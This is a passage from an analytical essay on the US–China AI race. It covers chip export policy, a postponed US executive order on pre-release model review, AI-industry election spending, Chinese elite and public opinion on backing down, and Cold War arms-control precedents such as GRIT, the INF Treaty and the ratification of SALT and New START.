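The same race argument cannot explain both a ban on chip sales to China and a decision to allow them. In 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia and AMD, another American chip designer, sell some less powerful AI chips to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes Amodei as saying the sales were "mortgaging our future". Lisa Su, the head of AMD, agreed that the United States should restrict its most advanced chips, but wanted other countries to build on American technology. David Sacks thought China would have more reason to develop its own chips if it could not buy American ones.

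In December 2025 Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip, in return for 25 percent of the revenue. Members of both parties objected. The decision goes against the argument that the United States should slow China down, but fits the argument that it should keep China dependent on American chips. Phenomenal World (2025) attributes the change in policy to technology companies having reached the limit of what they could earn under the controls. Trump also wanted a trade deal with Beijing and a share of the revenue.

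Both camps claimed that their policy would beat China, so the race argument could not settle the dispute. The companies' interests and Trump's own priorities probably settled it. The episode is also evidence against a simple theory of outbidding. If fear of looking soft on China controlled every decision, a president would probably not have approved the sales, especially when a majority of voters said they wanted to restrict them.

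### The order that Trump postponed

The clearest case of the race argument affecting a decision came in May 2026. Anthropic had built Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The Associated Press's *Trump Calls off Signing New of Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in April the treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting with bank executives to warn them about the model. Officials then drafted an order for the government to examine the most capable models before release.

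On 21 May, Trump called off the signing of an executive order on AI hours before the ceremony. Under the order, companies would have voluntarily given federal agencies their models 14 to 90 days before release, so that the agencies could look for dangers to banks, utilities and national security, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Binkley (2026) reports in *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* that Trump said the United States was leading China and he did not want to "get in the way of that lead". He also worried that oversight could block investment and jobs.

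By 2 June, Trump had issued an order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their models (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*). The race argument therefore seems to have delayed oversight by less than two weeks, and it may have helped reduce the maximum review period from 90 days to 30.

If American models were six months ahead and Chinese developers faced no delays of their own, a 90-day review would use up about half of that lead, and a 30-day review about a sixth. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because a company can work on its next model while officials test the current one. The race argument was therefore a reasonable objection to a long compulsory review, but a poor one to a short voluntary review.

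### The refusal to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies and governments to slow development, and Altman agreed with him. Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". Fear of losing the race to China was probably one of several reasons, though how much it mattered is hard to say. Trump had just agreed with Xi to set up an AI safety channel, and he had opposed most AI regulation for years. Stock markets and investment also depended heavily on AI.

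On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee safety. The accord is a partial defeat for the race argument, because Trump accepted that developers need outside scrutiny. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that thought it was falling behind could ignore it at little legal risk.

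### The part played by weak checks

The president made most of the federal decisions alone. Trump repealed Biden's order on his first day, and he could stop the May order a few hours before signing it because he did not need anyone's agreement. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that another draft order, which would create a self-regulatory body for companies with the most advanced models, circulated inside the administration without a decision. When policy depends this much on one person, companies have good reason to seek his favour. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent company each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, as did Altman personally.

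This power can also work against the race argument. Trump used it to allow sales of H200 chips to China over the objections of both parties in Congress. A president with few checks can resist hawks as easily as follow them. But such decisions, like executive agreements, are easy to reverse.

Congress has passed little legislation on AI. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported in September 2026 that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members passed AI safeguards. Ferguson (2026), a historian at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, writes that the federal government has resisted state initiatives while leaving the responsibility to Congress. Leaving it to Congress favours opponents of regulation, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. That means 41 senators can block an AI law, and the president can also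 veto it. The difficulty of getting bills through the Senate also protected state AI laws from a federal ban in 2025.

Officials also depend on companies for much of what they know about advanced AI. Most of Biden's and Trump's advisers on the subject came from technology companies, investors or research groups with strong views on AGI. This makes some race claims hard to check, such as a company's estimate of how long its lead over China will last. But the government also tests AI models itself, and in 2025 a Commerce Department centre published results in which DeepSeek's models trailed American ones. Information from companies can also lead officials to want more oversight, as Anthropic's warnings about Mythos did.

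Weak checks therefore help explain why the race argument could delay the May order so suddenly and why companies could concentrate on persuading a few people. They do not explain why officials found the argument convincing. For chips, the same weak checks produced the opposite result.

### Election spending and its results

AI companies and investors also tried to influence congressional elections, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money but may not give it directly to candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) explains that industry groups wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers behind them. The largest of these groups, Leading the Future, has support from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It promised to oppose policies that would help China gain superiority in AI.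 Its main opponent, Public First, wants stricter rules and gets part of its money from Anthropic.

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the following figures, with two races still undecided.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---:|---:|
| Spending on the midterms | at least $54 million | more than $63 million |
| Candidates supported for Congress | 48 | 17 |
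| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for Public First's. But Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway, so the difference shows little about the effect of its money. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan 2026) claims that most Republicans supported by AI super PACs lost, but this also shows little about the effect of the money, because Republicans did badly across the country that year.

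Bores, the New York State Assembly member who wrote the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic congressional primary in June. His defeat was the industry's most visible success, although Public First spent nearly twice as much to help him. At least one advertisement against him attacked the immigration enforcement work of Palantir, his former employer, rather than his effect on competition with China. The industry's consultants may have thought the race argument would not persuade Democratic voters in Manhattan.

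His defeat also hurt Leading the Future. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million donation because OpenAI employees objected so strongly, and Ron Conway, another major donor, left in October. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how AI groups changed tactics in response to public hostility. Sledge's analysis found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, while only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

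The biggest exception was in South Carolina, where groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* also reports that two Republican House candidates the network supported in Montana and North Carolina lost. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) notes that Trump had won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024, and describes Democrats winning in several states after campaigning against data centres and technology billionaires. In an exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. In addition, 43 cities voted to restrict data centres.

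These results suggest that being close to the AI industry can now hurt a candidate, but they are weak evidence about the race argument. Voters were reacting to electricity prices, jobs, cyberattacks and much else besides AI. Supporters of regulation also won seats, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who worked on Colorado's AI law. They will still need 60 votes in the Senate to pass most laws, and the industry may need only a few sympathetic members to block one.

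However, the industry can't count on everyone it helped. Jimmy Panetta, a California Democrat who received nearly $600,000 in support from Leading the Future, still talks about preserving American competitiveness. But Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. In Florida, the network spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and endorsed state AI regulation.

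## Chinese domestic politics and AI

Xi Jinping can lose the support of other senior officials, and the Communist Party can lose control of the country, as its Soviet counterpart did in 1991, although Xi cannot lose a national election and no opposition party can accuse him of being soft on the United States. The party treats the risk of losing power as a matter of national security. The State Council Information Office's white paper *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025) puts political security above everything else. It lists protecting party rule first among five tasks, ahead of economic development and territory, and keeping emerging technologies safe fifth.

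It is hard to tell how much Xi has to fear from his colleagues. In Weeks's study, civilian autocrats who answered to a party elite started fewer disputes than those who dominated their party. Xi abolished the limit on presidential terms in 2018 and has filled the leadership with allies, so he probably has more freedom than Khrushchev had. But the top leaders do not publish their debates, so outsiders would see the same public unity whether they agreed or disagreed about AI.

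### Ministries, provinces and nationalists

Chinese ministries want different things from AI. In 2023 the Cyberspace Administration, which censors the internet, alone issued a strict draft of the country's rules for generative AI. Six other agencies, including those responsible for industry and economic planning, joined it in issuing the milder final version. The agencies with an interest in growth had probably pushed back against the draft, though no public record shows who asked for what.

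Provincial officials compete to show Beijing results. According to a Chinese industry weekly, *网信产业动态周报* (2026), two central agencies told every province in June to choose at least 20 places for robots to practise real work, and wanted on the order of ten thousand robots in use by the end of the year. Officials with targets like these may invest in AI whether or not their province needs it. Xi asked in July 2025 whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Some of the spending that looks from abroad like a national race may therefore come from officials competing for promotion.

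Analysts can also overstate the role of such rivalries. Some once blamed China's assertiveness in the South China Sea on a navy acting independently, or on agencies that failed to coordinate. A bulletin from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) argued that developments in Sansha, the city China created to govern the disputed islands, challenged that interpretation.

Chinese nationalism comes from the public as well as the government. Researchers who analysed more than 8 million posts and comments on the social media platform Weibo found that nationalist messages from fans predicted patriotic posts by celebrities, while celebrities had little measurable influence on fans (University of Michigan, *Fans, not celebrities, drive nationalism on Chinese social media*, 2025). In five surveys of Chinese citizens, internet users and elites, the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss found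 that attitudes were more hawkish than dovish, especially among internet users and elites.

The leadership can encourage this feeling or suppress it. In testimony to an American commission, Weiss described how anti-Japanese protests in 2005 helped China argue against giving Japan a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. In the 1990s, by contrast, Beijing stifled protests over disputed islands to protect its relations with Japan. Foreign governments have trouble interpreting the protests that do occur. According to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*, a wave of state-led outrage may show real resolve, but it may also be a bluff, a distraction from problems at home or a sign of a struggle between factions.

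### Backing down in front of the Chinese public

In political science, an audience cost is the approval a leader loses by making a threat and not carrying it out. Researchers measure it by comparing public approval of two governments that do nothing in a crisis, only one of which had threatened to act. If 60 percent of people approve of the one that made no threat and 50 percent approve of the one that did, the audience cost is 10 percentage points.

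In *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises*, Weiss and Dafoe (2019) looked for such costs in China. They ran two national survey experiments among Chinese internet users between October 2015 and March 2016. One described an imaginary crisis, and the other reminded people of selected recent events in China's territorial and maritime disputes. They varied what people read about the government's words and actions, then asked how well the government was doing.

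People disapproved more of inaction when the government had explicitly threatened to use force. But they approved of vague threats that the government did not carry out. Approval also rose when the government justified restraint by promising success later or reminded people of China's past mistreatment by foreign powers. Chinese leaders can therefore lose support by backing down, but they can avoid much of that loss by choosing their words carefully.

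Li and Chen (2018) found the public less forgiving in experiments with 5,375 Chinese adults. Empty threats and broken commitments both drew substantial disapproval, because people worried about China's international reputation. The two studies are compatible if the public punishes leaders for breaking a specific promise but not for failing to act on general tough talk. In another Chinese experiment in 2015, people approved more of concessions when the leader cited the cost of conflict to China's development or accepted United Nations mediation. Only giving way to American military threats failed to raise approval.

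In the more recent *Reducing Audience Costs from Backing Down or Backing In*, Han and Fu study the opposite inconsistency, in which a government promises restraint and then escalates. They designed an experiment with eight versions of a territorial dispute, some of which include this reversal, and they expect it to lower approval too. If they are right, breaking a public promise to limit AI would slightly lower the government's approval at home, provided that Chinese citizens found out.

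Most official Chinese statements about AI are closer to bluster than to an explicit threat. When the Biden administration tightened its limits on AI exports in January 2025, China's foreign ministry promised "resolute actions" to protect Chinese companies but didn't specify what they would be (Shine's *China to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions*). A government that has made only vague statements like this could later accept an agreement with little political damage, especially if it presented restraint as a way to win in the long run. It would have more trouble if the public thought it had given in to American pressure.

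These experiments were about territory, on which Chinese opinion is unusually strong, and people may care much less about chips. Chinese respondents may also hide their disapproval. USC Dornsife reports that direct questions overstated support for the party by up to 28.5 percentage points compared with list experiments, which are more anonymous. If everyone exaggerated their support equally, comparisons between groups would still be valid. But if people hide their disapproval most when the government has just failed, the experiments understate how much disapproval backing down causes. A survey also can't show what disapproval leads to. A leader may ignore a fall of ten points, or may fear it as an early sign of protest.

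Events outside the surveys suggest that the public notices humiliation. Weiss (2016), in *Here's what China's people really think about the South China Sea*, reports that approval of the government dipped after American naval patrols in October 2015 and January 2016, which state media denounced. The government made these patrols seem important and then did not stop them. Loud denunciations of American chip controls could cause the same problem.

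State media can change opinion, but not always in the way the party needs. In *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, Fisman, Li and Miao (2025) showed people short videos about a proposed security law. Nationalist videos reduced the share willing to send the government critical feedback by 4.8 percentage points, from about 11 percent, while critical videos raised it by 6.6 points. *Does Negative Propaganda against Foreign Rivals Cultivate Regime-Stabilizing Attitudes?* uses over 800,000 Weibo posts and a survey experiment to argue that attacks on foreign rivals make people fear democracy without necessarily making them like their own government more.

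The public is harder to persuade when the official line changes suddenly. *Twisted tongue* (2025) found that inconsistent propaganda during China's abrupt retreat from its Covid restrictions in December 2022 lowered people's opinion of how the government had handled the disease. A quick turn from denouncing American containment to praising a joint AI agreement might raise similar doubts. But *Authoritarian Propaganda is Effective Across Political Contexts and Audiences*, a reanalysis of many experiments, found that propaganda was similarly effective in a wide range of settings, so the problem may be temporary.

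### Whether China is racing towards superintelligence

China's published plans are mostly about using AI. At a Politburo meeting in April 2025, Xi called for self-reliance, national mobilisation of resources and "application-oriented" development (Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025)). That August the government launched "AI Plus", a strategy for spreading AI through the economy. It covers science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation, and aims for 90 percent penetration of AI devices and agents by 2030. Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, described the competition between countries as a marathon with a blurred finishing line. He said the winner would be the country that spread AI most efficiently, not the one that made a breakthrough (Ma (2026), in *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*).

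Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University sees such plans as evidence that China's leaders are not trying to build superintelligence in order to dominate the world. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, argues that the Chinese government cares more about industrial applications than about reaching AGI first. Both think Americans have assumed that China has the same goals as some American companies.

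Some heads of Chinese companies want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that it is his company's goal. Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, said the same in February 2025, when his company announced that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud computing over three years. That September he called superintelligence the ultimate aim. Such statements help companies in both China and California attract researchers and investors, but Liang at least has organised his company around research for years. Jacob Helberg, a member of the US congressional commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI, said in 2024 that China was racing towards it.

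China's spending does not show clearly how much priority it gives to advanced models. China had the world's second-largest capacity for AI computing at the end of 2025, according to the industry weekly that reported the robot targets, but that total includes chips that recommend videos and run factories as well as those that train advanced models. Alibaba's three-year budget is also small compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that American companies are spending. The government does help developers of large models raise money. The weekly also reported that the securities regulator said in June 2026 it would let these developers use a stock market route for young technology companies.

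In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models such as Claude and GPT (Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026)). China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless. Even if the accusations are true, they show only that Chinese companies want to keep up with American models, which they would also need to do to sell ordinary software.

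Chinese regulation supports a similar reading. One article of the Cybersecurity Law, as amended from January 2026, commits the state both to support AI research and computing power and to strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision (Jin (2026), in *促进人工智能健康发展*). Separate rules for AI services that imitate people took effect in July. A government in a desperate race might have delayed such rules, but they mostly affect products that the public uses, so a laboratory could obey them all and still train the most powerful model it could.

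The public evidence suggests that several Chinese companies are pursuing AGI, while the government mainly has other goals. China built its first atomic bomb in secret and could have a secret state AGI project, but one on the scale of the largest American projects would need huge numbers of scarce chips and would be hard to hide completely. AI Plus also covers automated research and engineering, which could speed up AI development even if nobody intended an intelligence explosion.

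Policy could change quickly. In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, China's leader decides in 2026 that the country is falling too far behind and begins to nationalise AI research. The scenario is a forecast, not evidence, but the party has the power to do this, and an American breakthrough would give it a motive. Li Yan, of a Beijing research institute with ties to the state security ministry, wrote in June that Anthropic's Mythos could intensify geopolitical competition (Li 2026, in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*).

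### The spy chief's article

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published one of the most detailed official accounts so far of how China sees the dangers of AI. It appeared in *China Cyberspace*, a magazine run by the Cyberspace Administration. Chen calls AI a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers, according to the translation in Cowhig's *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026). He wants innovation to drive development, with security as the baseline.

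Chen's main fear was that others would use AI against the party. He warned that hostile forces could spread faked videos and political rumours, which might "directly threaten China's political security" (Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026)). He named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as new threats to Chinese computer systems. He also warned of foreign spying, leaks by Chinese users of foreign models, and the use of AI in warfare, giving the American and Israeli war with Iran as an example of the last. Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a New York Times report in Spanish, contrasts these concerns with the American debate about AI escaping human control.

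Some American coverage blurred that contrast. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* describes Chen's article as a warning that "runaway AI capabilities" could threaten party control. This makes Chen sound closer to American safety researchers than he is. An AI system that follows a foreign intelligence agency's instructions is under control, so American safety measures designed to keep AI obedient would not stop it.

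The day after Chen's article appeared, the foreign ministry answered Amodei's call for democracies to keep their lead over China. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global governance of AI (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026)). He was plainly replying to Americans, though the quoted words name no country. Guo's and Chen's statements fit together quite well, although Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them 'fearmongering'* presents them as competing messages. Chen was describing AI as a danger to China, while Guo was objecting to Americans who describe China as a danger.

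An unnamed American official told the Los Angeles Times that Chen's article accurately reflected private thinking in Xi's government, but outsiders cannot check that claim. Chen also runs a ministry that would gain power if the leadership took his warnings seriously, just as the American Air Force stood to gain from a missile gap. But The Christian Science Monitor's *AI in China* (2023) reported that the party was already linking AI to political security at a meeting Xi chaired in May 2023, so the fear predates Chen's article and others in the party share it. Chen therefore seems to be emphasizing the threat rather than inflating it.

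### Restraint and racing at once

Chinese officials' fear for the party's rule pushes policy in opposite directions, depending on what they think might endanger that rule. The table lists fears they have expressed and the responses each would probably lead to.

| Fear | Likely response | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies spread fake videos of leaders | Censorship and stricter rules for Chinese companies | Little |
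| American models find flaws in Chinese systems | Better Chinese models for defence | Faster |
| Chinese users leak secrets to foreign models | Chinese replacements | Faster |
| The American military gains from AI | More military AI | Faster |
| AI systems escape human control | Testing, limits and perhaps an agreement | Slower |

Loss of control over AI is the only risk that gives Beijing a strong reason to want both countries to slow down. The Party insists on controlling the army, the press and private business, so it has little reason to welcome a machine it cannot control. Chinese officials have begun to mention this risk more often. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) found growing concern about it in a new plan for Chinese AI standards. Kyle Chan of Brookings told the Los Angeles Times that Xi raised it in a speech in July 2026 and that China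 was watching the Hugging Face incident closely.

But that does not mean it would trust Washington. Daniel Remler of CNAS told the same newspaper that it would be "a huge leap" to conclude that Beijing sees an uncontrollable AI as a problem for international negotiation. The trust formula helps explain why. In the earlier example, a shared danger from racing reduced the trust a government needed to 0.50. Suppose Chinese leaders accept this danger but also believe that a much stronger American AI could bring down the party. If *S*, the payoff for holding back alone, falls from −4 to −14, they need trust of 11/12, or 0.92, so they would be less willing to leave the race even though they fear it more.

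The party might also restrain its own companies without slowing the country down. It has curbed powerful technology firms before, beginning with Alibaba's financial affiliate in 2020. If one company seemed close to superintelligence, leaders who feared its power could stop the project, but they could also take it over. Foreign observers might find it hard to tell at first which they had done.

### How Beijing reads the chip controls

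American officials usually justify chip controls on national security grounds, but Chinese officials describe them as an attempt to keep China poor and dependent. In January 2025 Guo said that Washington was misusing export controls to "maliciously suppress China" and depriving developing countries of their right to technological progress. Chen wrote in his 2026 article that countries ahead in AI might cite national security to restrict technology and monopolise industry standards. The controls also weaken American appeals for cooperation. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to advanced computing.

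China was pursuing self-reliance in chips well before the United States restricted AI chips in 2022, and Xi would probably have wanted Chinese-made chips even without the restrictions. The government set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014 and announced targets for domestic production in 2015. In *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, a review of the decade since 2014, Chen treated technological self-reliance and better defences against sanctions as goals of national security.

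But the controls did weaken the main opposition to that policy, which came from Chinese companies. Many of them preferred foreign chips, which were better and came with familiar software. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Triolo argues that the controls pushed Chinese companies to work with domestic suppliers they had avoided. The controls also supported the argument of officials who had called foreign chips unreliable.

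Beijing's response to looser US export controls is better evidence of its priorities than its complaints about the controls. After Washington let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in July 2025, China's Cyberspace Administration summoned the company to explain alleged security risks, and officials discouraged Chinese firms from buying the chip. A government that wanted only the best chips available would have had little reason to do this. The episode suggests that supporters of self-reliance had become strong enough to push through measures that hurt Chinese AI companies, although some officials may have been bargaining for a better chip.

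Outsiders have no records of the internal debate, so they cannot say how much of this strength came from American policy and how much from Xi's long-standing preferences. Either way, lifting the controls would probably not restore China's dependence on American chips, because Washington could restrict sales again and Chinese officials who had recommended relying on Nvidia would take the blame.

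## How distrustful rivals have reassured each other

American and Soviet leaders distrusted each other deeply, yet from 1963 they signed a series of agreements that limited their weapons or made war by accident less likely. Sometimes a leader made a concession that a hostile state would have avoided. At other times a president won over opponents at home, or the two countries found a deal under which cheating by either side would do little harm.

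### Announced concessions

In 1962 the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way to wind down an arms race without negotiating first. He called it graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One country announces a series of conciliatory steps in advance and invites its rival to respond in kind. It makes each step easy to check and carries it out on schedule, even if the rival has promised nothing. The first steps are small, and the country keeps enough nuclear weapons to retaliate against an attack. If the rival reciprocates, the next step is a little larger. If the rival tries to take advantage, the country resists just firmly enough to restore the earlier position and then tries again.

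President John F. Kennedy tried something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Soviet newspapers printed his speech in full, and the two governments agreed on a test ban within two months. The episode fits Osgood's scheme, but it is weak evidence that the announcement produced the treaty. Both governments had agreed to hold talks on a ban before Kennedy spoke, and he was giving up little because the United States had finished a large series of tests the previous autumn.

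Small steps provide weak reassurance because a hostile state can easily take them too. Suppose American analysts see a 30 percent chance that Moscow wants peace, and Moscow then withdraws some troops. If a peaceful government would do this 90 percent of the time and a hostile one 60 percent of the time, perhaps to save money, the analysts should raise their estimate only to 39 percent. If a hostile government would do it just 10 percent of the time, they should raise it to 79 percent. The withdrawal is a much stronger costly signal in the second case, even if Moscow gives up just as much in both.

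### Gorbachev's concessions

Mikhail Gorbachev started with a signal that required little sacrifice. In August 1985, five months after becoming Soviet leader, he stopped nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, pointing out that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests. Gorbachev extended the pause several times but resumed testing in February 1987.

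Gorbachev conceded more in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, eliminating all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Gorbachev also accepted inspections on Soviet soil and dropped his demand that Reagan first limit missile defence. But even a hostile Soviet government might have accepted these terms, because longer-range Soviet missiles could still hit the same targets in Europe and the United States removed missiles that could reach Soviet territory in about ten minutes.

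In December 1988 Gorbachev announced that he would cut Soviet forces by 500,000 troops and 10,000 tanks within two years, whatever the West did. The cuts included six tank divisions stationed in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. A government planning to invade Western Europe would have been reluctant to withdraw divisions it needed at the front. Even this did not convince the new administration of George H. W. Bush, whose national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, said in January 1989 that the Cold War was not over and that Gorbachev might be trying to divide the Western alliance. Most American doubts faded only after Moscow let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall later that year.

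Kydd's theory of costly signals explains this better than Osgood's scheme, because Gorbachev made larger concessions even though Washington was slow to answer his earlier ones. The main objection is that the Soviet economy was in trouble, so even a hostile leader might have cut the army. But economic trouble would explain the number of troops Gorbachev cut better than his choice of the tank divisions closest to the West. A change of leader may also have helped in itself. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) summarises a book by the political scientist Jane Vaynman, who argues that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

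The INF Treaty outlasted the Soviet Union, and Russia took over most of the Soviet obligations under it. By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed the missiles it banned, so no later government had to carry out that difficult step. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied this and made its own accusations about American missile-defence launchers in Europe. The Trump administration left the treaty in 2019. It also objected that China, which had never joined, could build as many of these missiles as it liked.

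### Hawks at home and abroad

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, tested the old idea that only a hawk like Nixon could have gone to China. They asked Americans to judge a president who either made a peaceful gesture towards China or left relations as they were. Some read that the president was a hawk and others that he was a dove.

The gesture was unpopular in both cases, but it raised disapproval by 35 percentage points for a dove and only 12 for a hawk, the two researchers report on the political science site Good Authority. People had more confidence in a peace policy when a hawk chose it, and they tended to see a hawk who made peace as a moderate. The hawk kept an advantage whether China responded with friendship or exploited the gesture. These results measure disapproval in a survey, though, and a fall in approval might lose a real president few votes.

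When a hawk makes a conciliatory gesture, a rival country may suspect a trick. In two survey experiments in 2021, about 4,600 Americans read that a Russian leader was closing military bases in the Arctic, then said whether the United States should close some of its own. The table shows the percentage who wanted to reciprocate.

| | Russian hawk | Russian dove |
|---|---:|---:|
| United States stronger in the Arctic, Russia closes one of seven bases | 30 | 46 |
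| Russia stronger in the Arctic, Russia closes one of nine bases | 17 | about 20 |

In both experiments, people were 31 percentage points more likely to believe that the dove wanted peace. This made little difference when Russia would still be stronger after closing a base. When Russia closed seven of its nine bases, support for reciprocating rose from 18 to 44 percent overall. The larger concession made people more willing to reciprocate, as signalling theory predicts, but did not significantly reduce the dove's advantage in either experiment.

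A rivalry may be easiest to end when a hawk leads the country with more domestic opposition to peace and a dove leads the other. Reagan and Gorbachev roughly fit this description. Trump may have some of Reagan's advantage at home when he deals with China, but by this logic Beijing has more reason to doubt any friendly gesture he makes.

### The price of ratification

A dove can still get a treaty through the Senate, but has to pay more for it. In *The Ratification Premium*, Kreps, Saunders and Schultz make this argument with a game model and four case studies. Their model gives each politician a payoff of

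(1 − *m*) + *gm*/(*m* + *r*)

Here *m* is the share of its resources that the country spends on its military, *r* is the rival's share, and *g* measures how much the politician values international gains compared with spending at home. Hawks have a higher *g*. The politician's preferred *m* is √(*gr*) − *r*.

Suppose a country spends 8 percent of its resources on its military and its rival spends 5 percent. A treaty would require the rival to cut to 2 percent. A hawkish president with a *g* of 0.45 would want to spend about 7.5 percent if the rival kept the treaty and 10 percent if it cheated. For a dovish president with a *g* of 0.2, those figures would be about 4 and 5 percent. The hawk would therefore agree to a small cut only if the rival seemed trustworthy, but the dove would want to cut spending anyway. Senators who know less than the president about the rival can therefore learn something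 about its trustworthiness if a hawk signs the treaty, but very little if a dove does.

A dovish president can convince other senators that a treaty is safe by winning over a well-informed, hawkish senator whom they trust. The senator may want something in return, usually military spending that the treaty does not limit. Other senators can believe the endorsement even if they know the president paid for it, because the senator would demand much more to support an unsafe treaty. If the senator would demand $5 billion to support a safe treaty and $50 billion to support an unsafe one, a $5 billion deal is good evidence that the treaty is safe.

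Kreps and her co-authors compare two pairs of nuclear arms agreements, each with one Republican and one Democratic president.

| Agreement | President | What the president offered | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | Submarines, bombers and other spending that he mostly wanted anyway | Approved 88–2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Growth of about 4 percent in defence spending | No vote |
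| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | George W. Bush | Very little | Approved unanimously |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | $85 billion over ten years to modernise nuclear weapons | Approved 71–26 |

SALT II set equal limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. Many senators suspected that the Soviet Union would cheat, and the revolution in Iran had just deprived the United States of the listening posts it used to monitor Soviet missile tests. Carter also had a reputation as a dove. He had promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons, and had then cancelled the B-1 bomber.

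Carter first sought the support of Henry Jackson, a hawkish Democrat, who compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, also opposed it. That left Sam Nunn, a Democrat whom other senators trusted on military matters. Nunn wanted defence spending to grow by 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while Carter had asked for 3 percent. On 12 December 1979 Carter announced an increase of about 4 percent. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, and Carter gave up on ratification.

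Kreps and her co-authors believe that Carter came close to succeeding. They cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who thought the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in the second half of August. It is hard to be sure, because the foreign relations committee approved the treaty by only 9 votes to 6 in November, and Nunn and 18 other senators were still complaining about American military weakness five days after Carter's announcement.

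SALT II restrained both countries even though it was never ratified. Reagan had called it "fatally flawed", but as president he mostly kept to its limits, and in 1985 he ordered a missile submarine dismantled to stay within them. The Soviet Union had working missile factories and could have added warheads quickly if the limits had collapsed. Reagan abandoned the treaty in 1986, citing Soviet violations. By then it would have expired even if it had been ratified.

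New START limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads. Its terms were similar to those of Bush's Moscow Treaty, but Obama had much more trouble with the Senate than Bush did. Republicans suspected that Obama was too eager for a deal. Senator Jeff Sessions argued that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons could not negotiate effectively with Russia. Obama offered $80 billion for nuclear modernisation in May 2010 and raised this to $85 billion after Republicans did well in the November elections. Jon Kyl, the Republican he had spent months trying to persuade, withdrew his support anyway. Obama kept the offer open and won over Senator Bob Corker, and the Senate approved the treaty with the votes of about a third of its Republicans.

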